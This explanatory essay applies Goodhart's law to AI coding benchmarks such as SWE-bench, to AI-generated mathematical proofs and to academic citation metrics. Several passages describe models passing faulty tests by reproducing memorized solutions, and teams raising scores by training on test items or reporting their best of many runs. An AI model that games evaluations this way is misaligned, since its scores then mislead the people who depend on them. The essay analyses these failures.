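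OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the problems on the old test and 33.2 percent on the new one. To check whether the new test was simply easier, OpenAI compared problems of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen there too. The developers had evidently removed many bad problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the benchmark and was "confident" that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were still flawed.

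A flaw rate of that size is harmless when the best models solve a third of the problems, but not when they solve four fifths, as they did by early 2026.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers checked each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

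They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of how the programmer had written them. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed immediately.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One human fix had dealt with three separate issues. The model was told about one of them, and the tests covered all three.
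- The other 7 had assorted faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that were hard for o3. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4 percent, would be faulty, well above Epoch AI's estimate. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than 3 points above the record at the time. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and so had an interest in the verdict, but it named several of the faulty problems, and anyone can inspect them.

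Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, well above that supposed ceiling and up from 80.8 percent for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In June, R&D World (2026) listed 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5. A score of 93.9 percent means about 469 solved problems. Since only 418 problems were free of known faults, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones, and Mythos 5 at least 59.

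The ceiling is therefore less strict than in the answer-key example. A truthful assistant can never match a wrong answer in the key, but a good programmer might pass a faulty test by following the project's habits and choosing the expected function name, or by fixing two related issues without being asked. Code that passes a faulty test can still be correct, but the last 10 or 15 points partly measure how well a model guesses unstated requirements, which is a different skill from fixing the reported issue.

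### Bad tests and remembered answers

A model could also pass a faulty test by reproducing the original solution from its training data. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public and AI developers train on public code, so OpenAI warned about this when it released the benchmark. By 2026 it had evidence from GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

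OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, trying different ways to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

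Bad tests and remembered answers are separate faults. If OpenAI repaired every test, the artificial ceiling would disappear, but models would still remember solutions. Models would have no solutions to remember if it wrote 500 new problems, but correct solutions would still fail if the new tests were equally bad. The bad tests are an extremal fault because they matter little until scores approach the ceiling. Remembered answers are a causal fault because they raise the score without any improvement in programming, and they can do so at any score level.

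Each fault makes the other worse. A model trained on the original fix can meet the unstated requirements, so memorization helps most on problems with bad tests. As scores rise, those problems make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so near the top a developer can gain more from the model's exposure to the answers than from improving its programming ability.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization had contributed. A program compared each of the model's solutions with the human one and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. At the program's main setting, Anthropic removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems from each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of the 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified remained. Mythos Preview had also improved on private tests. Anthropic concluded that memorization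 did not explain the gain, although the results were consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder problems.

This is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at programming than Opus 4.6. The benchmark is still unreliable, though, because the filter removes remembered solutions but leaves in problems where a model passed a bad test by guessing well.

### Saturation

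Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require the top models' scores to be both statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark allows. They use the term stagnation when the scores are close together but far below that maximum. Stagnation may end when someone invents a better method.

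Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with chance variation. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 93 percent. Treated as 22 questions, the test has a standard error of 7.1 points and an index of 0.92, or "very high". With all 500 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the index is 0.17, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used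 the full number of questions on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their claim about how many are saturated.

Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

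Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may cluster near the ceiling of a valid benchmark because they have mastered the task, as when every student really has earned a 2.1. The index can't distinguish this from a cluster held back by bad questions. It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling.

### Warning signs

Reading the failures is more informative. In the running example, suppose an assistant answers the 25 flawed questions truthfully, so the key marks all of them wrong. At a score of 350, it has 150 failures, and 17 percent of them come from errors in the key. That share is 50 percent at 450 and 83 percent at 470. If a few experts examined the leader's failures every year, the field would see the share climb well before any assistant reached 475. The work also takes less time as scores rise, because there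 are fewer failures to read.

Slowing progress is a weaker sign, because a plateau may mean either that the test is exhausted or that nobody has had the next good idea yet. A slowdown prompted OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults, but the record then rose by 13 points within two months.

When a model solves a problem that experts consider impossible as written, the score is probably measuring something besides the intended skill. Test designers could keep a few known bad questions in the test to detect this and leave them out of the official score.

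All these checks examine the test. To learn whether the score still tracks the aim, researchers have to repeat the original comparison on the new top-scoring assistants. In the running example, that means watching people use assistants that score 450. Often nobody in a research community is responsible for this. The teams are busy raising the score, and whoever built the benchmark may have moved on.

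### Why a replacement restarts the problem

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public problems are harder and cover four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it was also moving its public dashboard to the new test, because models were nearing the ceiling of older tests. R&D World's table in June still gave SWE-bench Verified results for four Anthropic models, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

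The best score on the new benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in much the same way and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the problems are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken problems, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. In one that The Decoder describes, the instructions called for a single space, but the hidden test accepted only two spaces. Other tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

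These faults were easy to overlook at first. When the best model scored 23.3 percent, it failed about 561 problems, so even if those included all 249 broken ones, more than half of its failures were on sound problems. A model that scores 80.3 percent fails only 144, so it must have received credit on at least 105 broken problems. Because some tests are too strict and others too lenient, nobody can say what score a perfect programmer would get.

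The new benchmark also had the same weakness as the old one. Both took their tests from the histories of real projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular change, often after long discussion. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models. That should produce better tests, and AI models have made it much cheaper to search tests for faults. But the developers can only check the new benchmark against models that exist when they release it, and the scores that matter most will come from later models.

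## Causal failure: raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal

Suppose one of the hundred teams gives its assistant an encyclopedia to learn from. The assistant now knows more facts, so it answers more of the 500 questions correctly and climbs the ranking. But it is no less willing to mislead, and it still praises a user's weak business plan to please them. The team has raised the score in a way that does little for the field's goal. The assistant would also do better on 500 new questions of the same kind, so the higher score isn't luck. The same method works for an assistant near the bottom of the ranking, so the gain isn't an effect of extreme scores either.

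### Three causal structures

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three structures that produce causal failure. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing affects another.

Someone can act on a shared cause of the aim and the measure:

aim ← shared cause → measure

For example, assistants that learn from well-sourced text might both mislead users less and score higher. Write this as

V = X + E₁ and U = X + E₂,

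where X is the quality of the text and the two errors are independent. If X has a variance of 4 and each error has a variance of 1, the correlation between U and V is 0.8. Now every team buys the best text available. X is the same for all assistants, only the errors differ, and the correlation falls to 0. Users are better off, because the assistants have improved, but a buyer can no longer learn anything about V by comparing scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Afterwards, the pupils' results on two different tests will probably agree less than before.

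Someone can also act on a step between the aim and the measure:

aim → intermediate step → measure

A candid assistant admits when it doesn't know something. Suppose the answer key gives credit for saying "I don't know" to questions that nobody can answer. A team could add a rule that produces this answer whenever a question looks unanswerable. The admission would then come from the rule rather than from candour, so the score would rise while the assistant misled people as much as before.

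Finally, someone can set the measure directly:

aim → measure ← direct change

A team that trains on the 500 questions and their answers does this, and so does a developer whose coding model reproduces remembered fixes. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which someone finds an additional cause of the measure that has no effect on the aim. The encyclopedia is roughly of this kind, since the score depends on both knowledge and candour and the team raised only the knowledge. (If the assistant had misled users mainly out of ignorance, the encyclopedia would have served the aim quite well.)

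This failure can happen even when nobody misunderstands anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be correct, but if the planner builds enough windmills in one place, they will slow the wind and the model will no longer apply there.

### Selection or intervention

Causal failure does not occur when people only select among existing cases without altering them. Suppose the teams that teach their assistants the most facts also tend to work hardest on candour, so that an existing assistant that scores one standard deviation higher is on average 0.6 standard deviations more candid. A hospital that picks an assistant scoring two standard deviations above average can then expect its candour to be 1.2 standard deviations above average. But if a team takes an average assistant and raises its score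 by two standard deviations using an encyclopedia, its candour stays average, even though its score now matches that of the hospital's assistant.

Selection alone can't produce this gap. Someone who wrongly believes that knowledge causes candour but only chooses among finished assistants will still get a more candid one. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such a mistake can make regressional or extremal failure worse, but won't lead to causal failure until someone acts on it.

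The test is harder to apply to a research community, because the people selecting can rarely choose from a pool in which nobody has acted to raise the score. Once some teams have bought encyclopedias, the hospital will find their assistants among the top scorers. If half of those at its chosen score are average assistants with an encyclopedia, the expected candour drops from 1.2 to 0.6, even though the hospital has changed nothing. So we have to ask whether the score would be a good guide if nobody had acted to raise it.

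### The declaration of September 2026

The largest recent case is in mathematics. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September 21 the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems in most areas of mathematics. A declaration by 25 Fields medallists appeared in the same week as the Navier–Stokes solution, and its website listed over 7,200 signatories by September 16.

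According to the text that Tao published, famous problems used to serve as landmarks by which mathematicians could judge whether they understood a subject better. A solution was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians then spent years presenting, discussing and simplifying those methods, until a graduate student could learn them from a textbook. Some of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

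The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that companies rush to announce the solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. They expect ideas conceived by AI to remain unused unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. They also warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground", presumably because people work less on a problem once it is settled.

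Mathematicians were arguing for the importance of understanding before machines began to beat them at solving problems. In 1994, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. The Leiden Declaration, which came out of a workshop in the Netherlands and preceded the Navier–Stokes solution by about three months, is based on the same view. Harris, a co-author of the declaration, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

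### How a solution stopped being evidence

The declaration's argument relies on two causal links. The more obvious one is that mathematicians needed a new idea before they could solve an old problem:

new understanding → solution

The other is that people learn from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it:

work on the problem → understanding

work on the problem → solution

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of the second. At about the age of 11, Gowers, later a Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and eventually noticed that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences, you end up with a constant sequence in which every term is n!. (For squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 gives 3, 5, 7 and then 2, 2.) This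 got him no closer to a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later in his education. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares such gains to browsing in a library. He recalls that readers who went to the shelf for one book often found a more useful one beside it, which doesn't happen when they look up the book online.

AI adds a third route:

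computation → solution

No human has to have the idea or do the work. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Klowden and Tao expected mathematicians increasingly to encounter proofs whose production was "decoupled" from the reasoning that people need in order to discover and understand them. In a talk described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said that mathematicians used to rely on outcomes alone, and that this worked until somebody automated outcomes without the process.

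Klowden and Tao also write that experienced readers judge a proof partly by its "smell". Part of a good smell is the sense that the proof explains why the result holds, making clear which steps are crucial, which are routine and what might carry over to other problems. An AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that are valid but that readers learn very little from. A formal verification program such as Lean can check that each step follows, but not whether anyone has learned anything, or even whether the formal statement is the intended one. For example, if someone forgets to exclude zero when formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, a computer can certify that the theorem is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

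Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, reconstructs an argument about AI and mathematics as a version of Goodhart's law in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*. Famous puzzles attract mathematicians because outsiders can recognize a solution. People typically had to generate new ideas to solve these puzzles, and the solutions were evidence that the ideas were useful. If AI can solve the puzzles without generating ideas that people find intuitive, AI companies get the prestige and mathematics gains little. Goedecke accepts the structure of this argument but thinks it is unclear whether AI systems lack new ideas, because people have repeatedly said AI could not do something a few months before it did.

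This doubt matters less than it seems to, because the causal claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that AI-generated solutions contain no new ideas. The weak form is that they may contain many, but no person has acquired them yet. If the aim is human understanding, the weak form is enough to break the causal link. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a machine that understands its own results, explains them beautifully and has excellent taste in questions. Even this machine wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, because people would still have to read its explanations.

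"Certain sign" was probably too strong even before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed reflected people's desire for a proof they could understand, and had little to do with whether the theorem was true. It was already possible to solve a problem without gaining insight, but it took a special effort for each problem.

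### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that month that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each manuscript counts as one result, the collection took the equivalent of about 2,200 hours, slightly more than one person works in a year.

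Reading takes longer. Suppose a specialist needs two weeks to understand one manuscript well enough to explain it to colleagues. The whole collection would then take one specialist 1,444 weeks, or about 30 years of work. Three hundred specialists could finish in about five weeks, but they would have to want to do it, and another release could arrive before they finished. OpenAI added formal proofs for many of the results but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, so readers have to reconstruct most of the process themselves.

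If the number of solved problems still indicated how much mathematicians understood, their understanding would have increased sharply overnight, but hardly anyone seems to believe that it did. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which would be unnecessary if the understanding had come with the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics went further in *Statements* (2026), rejecting the claim that the release advanced the subject at all and calling the release "a demonstration of power". That rejection seems too strong, because mathematicians can still study a correct proof that nobody has studied yet.

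Selection explains part of the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. In Quanta Magazine's July panel discussion, *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out that some old problems can be solved with existing techniques as soon as someone with the right background looks at them. A model that tries 1,000 problems and solves the easiest 1 percent produces ten good papers, which would be a fantastic year for a mathematician. Those ten solutions would be little evidence of new ideas, even if a person had found them the same way. Selection can't account for results like Navier–Stokes, on which many capable people had worked hard.

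*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) presents signs that mathematical output is rising while engagement falls. The number of combinatorics papers has risen steeply since late 2021, but both questions and answers have declined on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's research questions. The decline began before AI could have caused it, as discussion moved to other platforms, but Litt attributes much of the drop since early 2025 to AI. Three groups also produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture at almost the same time, so a count of papers would include the same advance three times. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found their proofs.

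Litt also describes how the aim could suffer, beyond failing to advance as the proxy rises. As models get better at finishing a problem from a few key ideas, talking about unfinished work becomes risky, and several colleagues have told Litt that they now refuse to do it. Such conversations are one of the main ways mathematicians learn from each other. If departments keep rewarding solved conjectures, the best career strategy may be what Litt calls a slot machine, in which a researcher asks an AI agent to choose conjectures, resolve them and check the work. Litt presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction, and a few colleagues' remarks are weak evidence of a trend.

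### A new regime

The same events might be an extremal failure. Mathematicians had observed the link between solutions and insight only when solutions were rare and came from people, and current conditions are far outside that range.

The two explanations have different implications for easy problems. If the link between proxy and goal broke only in extreme conditions, an AI-generated proof of a modest result should be about as enlightening as a human one. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved several problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Klowden and Tao note that its formally verified solutions contained many redundant or inexplicable steps. The problems were hard for teenagers but far from the frontier of research, so the route to the solution seems to matter more than how far the solution lies outside past experience.

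The failure has an extremal component, though, because the number of readers is limited. Suppose a field can properly study 200 major results a year. If it gets 50, the community can absorb them all, but if it gets 1,000, at least 800 go unstudied, and further results add nothing to what the community understands. The same would happen with papers written by humans, except that human authors would at least understand their own.

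The type of failure also depends on whose point of view one takes. The candidates who ran the models intervened, but a hiring committee that only reads their lists of solved problems did not. To the committee, this looks much like a change in regime, because the lists have started to come from a different process.

### Companies with other aims

Many mathematicians blame the companies' motives. Harris told AFP that the leading labs are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract investment (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). The Silicon Reckoner newsletter essay *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* proposes a different motive, that training a model on mathematics improves its general reasoning. Kontorovich thinks that AI companies value theorems because they are great marketing, and that the companies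 will soon need to offer something else.

These motives are plausible and at least partly explain why companies chose famous problems, worked so fast and announced the results so loudly, but they don't explain why a solution has stopped indicating insight. If a publicly funded institute had built the same model purely out of love for mathematics and asked it to settle Navier–Stokes, someone would still have had to work out what the proof meant. Litt similarly argues that the basic issue is the technology, not the labs' behaviour, and that mathematicians need a plan that doesn't depend on AI capabilities disappearing. Individual researchers, many of whom presumably care about mathematics, can already produce papers they haven't read.

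M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, is blunter in one of the replies to the declaration that Proofs and Prompts published. Doğan argues that corporations have commercial objectives and that mathematicians had no reason to expect otherwise. Doğan thinks the declaration should have examined mathematicians' own incentives, since departments count papers and citations. In Doğan's view, it would be strange to build such institutions for decades and then blame machines for being efficient at what the institutions reward.

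### A proxy that was already overvalued

Doğan's objection suggests that theorems were a poor proxy even before machines could prove them. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives the best-developed version of this argument in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). Its motto is Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

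Bessis illustrates this with two papers of his own. In one, he developed a new conceptual framework in Garside theory, an obscure area. The paper's main theorem was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, which were the real achievement. He never submitted it to a journal. In the other, he used one of those definitions as a "magic ingredient" to settle a well-known conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. Bessis calls the self who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions. He jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions are worth zero points and expository work counts negative, and he quotes G. H. Hardy's remark that exposition is work for second-rate minds.

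Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes theorems as the residue of mathematical work and says the profession mistook them for its product long before AI. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said on the Quanta panel that mathematicians have always valued understanding and storytelling but have used "various proxies" that technology now forces them to examine.

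All this is compatible with the causal account, because a proxy can err in two directions. Bessis complains that insight often went unrewarded when it didn't lead to a difficult theorem, while the declaration claims that a solved problem nearly always came with insight. His own career fits both claims, since the definitions earned little credit by themselves and solving the conjecture required new insight. Before AI, the proxy missed a great deal of good work but rarely counted empty work as good, whereas now it can make both errors.

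The old overvaluation of solutions made the new failure more damaging. If mathematicians had awarded most jobs and prizes for definitions and explanations, a flood of solutions would have disturbed them much less.

### Solving problems as part of the aim

The replies to the declaration mostly dispute either the aim or the permanence of the break. Gowers disputes the aim. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he doesn't accept that solving problems is only a tool. He places mathematicians on a spectrum between people who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means, and people for whom it is the reverse. He thinks having both has been good for the subject, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

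If Gowers is right, a solved problem is partly an end in itself. Suppose we write the community's aim as

V = aS + bK,

where S stands for answers to open questions and K for human understanding. When AI raises S and leaves K alone, V rises by a for each unit of S. People who put a at zero see pure causal failure, while those who put b at zero see a triumph. Most mathematicians are presumably somewhere in between, and nobody knows what the average weights are. Litt thinks it has become clear that there is no consensus on the goals, and that mathematicians got by without one because they could pursue all of them by proving theorems. The break has made a disagreement visible that previously had few practical consequences.

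In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford thinks that many statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs, which he shares, with the aims of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. This seems right but incomplete, because most people acquired that ability by working in the familiar way.

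Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't worked through, and he sees verified AI-generated proofs as more tools of that kind. They are useful, but someone who knows only that a theorem holds in three dimensions can't apply it in four, whereas someone who understands the proof may see whether the argument carries over.

### Learning from a finished proof

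The most hopeful reply is that understanding can come after the solution. In 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Kontorovich, people used the ideas in that counterexample about a week later to settle a seemingly unrelated question, the sum-product problem, also in the negative. Here the causal order was

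computation → solution → human understanding → another solution.

A solution can therefore stop being evidence that someone understands and still help people understand. Goedecke adds that it is easier to work out why a statement is true once you know that it is, because you no longer worry about wasting your time. He expects something like what happened in chess, where top players have learned from computers even though their moves are often baffling.

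We can't infer from one case how often this will happen, and the unit distance result may have been unusually easy to learn from. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's observation that most of the celebrated AI results up to that summer were counterexamples. A counterexample is a definite object that people can analyze, whereas a long proof may contain no single idea to extract. Gowers also said that models can prove difficult statements, and OpenAI's October results included long-sought proofs.

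By then OpenAI had largely adopted the distinction that the medallists drew. On October 26 it announced three more results: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain hard problems, and a result in the theory of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and treats turning them into scientific understanding as a separate task. The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to do this. If that description is accurate, counting AI-generated solutions is a poor way to measure progress in understanding, as counting telescope images would be in astronomy.

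The shepherds recommended a different approach for each result. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report based on interviews by The Verge, OpenAI published the mathematics for anyone to interpret, planned for an outside group to interpret the computer science, and held back the physics until outside experts decided how to release it. The researchers interviewed were impressed by the results but annoyed that OpenAI was choosing who would control the process. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted also objected. In a statement quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), the group replied that understanding "should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". The group saw no scientific reason for further delay because the formal proofs were complete.

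The advisory group has the better argument on access, since nobody can predict who will find the useful idea in a proof, and the people who settled the sum-product problem needed to see the counterexample first. But open access doesn't give anyone a reason to read. Chess players study computer moves because it helps them win games, but a mathematician who spends a year explaining an AI-generated proof is doing expository work, which, by Bessis's account, the profession has never rewarded much.

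## Adversarial failure: researchers and institutions with aims of their own

In an adversarial failure, people know that somebody relies on a proxy and use it to serve different aims of their own. For example, a mathematician may agree that understanding is the point of mathematics and still not spend a year explaining an AI-generated proof, because the next hiring committee will count theorems. The mathematician makes this choice because they want a job as well as wanting the subject to flourish, not because they are mistaken about what causes what.

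### Where the motive comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant call one of their two cases "adversarial misalignment". In this case, the agent already has a separate aim and exploits a measure that it knows the regulator will use. For example, a company isn't paid for a high score itself but uses the score to sell its products.

In the cobra effect, the regulator supplies the motive. If W is what the agent wanted to begin with, a reward for the proxy U changes the agent's aim to

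W + U.

In the cobra story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call only "(supposedly) historical", the breeders left India with more cobras than before. They responded to the bounty by intervening, as a team does when it trains its assistant on the 500 questions. An agent can also respond to a reward by selection alone, as when a team runs an unchanged assistant many times and submits the best result. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "non-causal" cobra effect, and it works by making regressional or extremal failure worse.

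How to stop the behaviour depends on where the motive comes from. If funders stopped giving grants for high scores, most teams would have little reason to train on the questions, but the company would carry on for as long as buyers looked at the ranking.

### The best of twenty runs

Suppose an assistant's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because it words its answers slightly differently each time. A team that runs it 20 times and reports only the best result adds on average

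1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points,

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The assistant has not improved at all.

Now let two teams compete for first place. The better assistant averages 452 points and its rival averages 450.

| Who reports the best of 20 runs | Chance that the better assistant ranks first |
|---|---|
| Neither team | 83% |
| Only the weaker team | 32% |
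| Both teams | 96% |

If the team with the better assistant reports a single run while its rival reports the best of 20, it loses two times out of three, so it has a strong reason to copy its rival even if it dislikes the practice. Once both teams do it, the ranking is more accurate than it was at the start, because the best of 20 runs varies less than a single run. But both teams now have to do 20 runs, and anyone who takes their scores at face value overrates both assistants by 2.8 points. Averaging the same 20 runs would have put the better assistant first almost every time without inflating the scores, but a team that reports its average is at a disadvantage while the other reports its best.

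A research community can be its own adversary when its members' individual interests conflict with their shared aim. Every team may sincerely want assistants that don't mislead people, but a team that exaggerates gets the whole career benefit, while the damage to the field's knowledge is spread over everyone.

Surveys by Fong and Wilhite suggest that many researchers feel this conflict. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) reports that the surveys went to more than 110,000 scholars in eighteen disciplines and drew about 12,000 responses. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating metrics, yet many felt pressure to take part. Only about one scholar in nine responded, so the exact proportions may not hold for everyone, but we would expect this combination of disapproval and participation from the better team in the table.

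### Longer author lists and shorter papers

Fire and Guestrin looked for signs of gaming in data on more than 120 million papers. Among papers with at least five references, the average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000. The share of papers that cite earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67 percent in 1950 to 8.29 percent in 2014. Fire and Guestrin conclude that publication and citation counts have become targets and are no longer good measures.

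The trends are real, but they are weak evidence of gaming because the study has no comparison group of researchers who lacked the incentive. Suppose four researchers who each write one paper a year alone start to work together and put all four names on every paper. Each now has four papers a year, although the group still produces four. They may do this to lengthen their publication lists, or because each paper now needs a statistician and a geneticist. In both cases, a committee that counts papers to compare them with an older colleague will be misled.

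Larger teams could also explain the rise in self-citation. An average team of 4.5 authors with four earlier papers each has up to 18 papers of its own to cite, several times as many as one or two authors would have had in the 1950s. The share of papers with a self-citation rose less, slightly more than doubling.

Fire and Guestrin's account is also hard to test, because it can explain almost any change. They point out that papers with longer titles, abstracts and reference lists tend to get more citations, and take the growth of all three as a sign that authors are chasing citations. But longer papers also tend to get more citations, and papers have become shorter, which they explain as a way to publish more of them. Authors may well be pursuing both citations and publications, but if longer abstracts and shorter papers both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what would count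 against it.

They also suggest that researchers publish poorer papers to raise their publication counts, since 72 percent of all papers from 2009 had no citations after five years. However, that figure comes from their full dataset, which includes news items and letters. Among papers with at least five references, it was 26 percent. The share of papers without citations has fallen over time, though the number of such papers has grown.

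### Why the h-index lost touch with awards

A better test would compare a measure with independent evidence of what it is meant to capture. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) does this for the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and many institutions now consult it when hiring, promoting or funding researchers.

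Koltun and Hafner took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and traced their awards, from Nobel Prizes to fellowships of learned societies. They compared the rankings by h-index and by awards using a correlation called Kendall's τ. If we pick two researchers at random and ignore ties, a τ of 0.34 means that the same one ranks higher in both rankings 67 percent of the time. A τ of 0 means that this happens half the time, as it would by chance.

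In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average over all fields and data sources fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

The drop in physics may be partly due to highly cited physicists joining enormous collaborations, although it also came a few years after Hirsch's proposal, as it would if the measure had failed after becoming a target. Averaged across these physicists, the number of coauthors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. If a collaboration lists all of its 3,000 members on each of its 100 most cited papers, and each of those papers has 600 citations, then every member has an h-index of at least 100, including the newest student, and the index is of little use for comparing them.

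To test this explanation, Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. In the example, each member would get a fifth of a citation per paper. The correlation between this fractional index and awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Self-citation and citation trading would also inflate the fractional index, so its stability suggests that they contributed much less to the decline than the change in the number of authors per paper.

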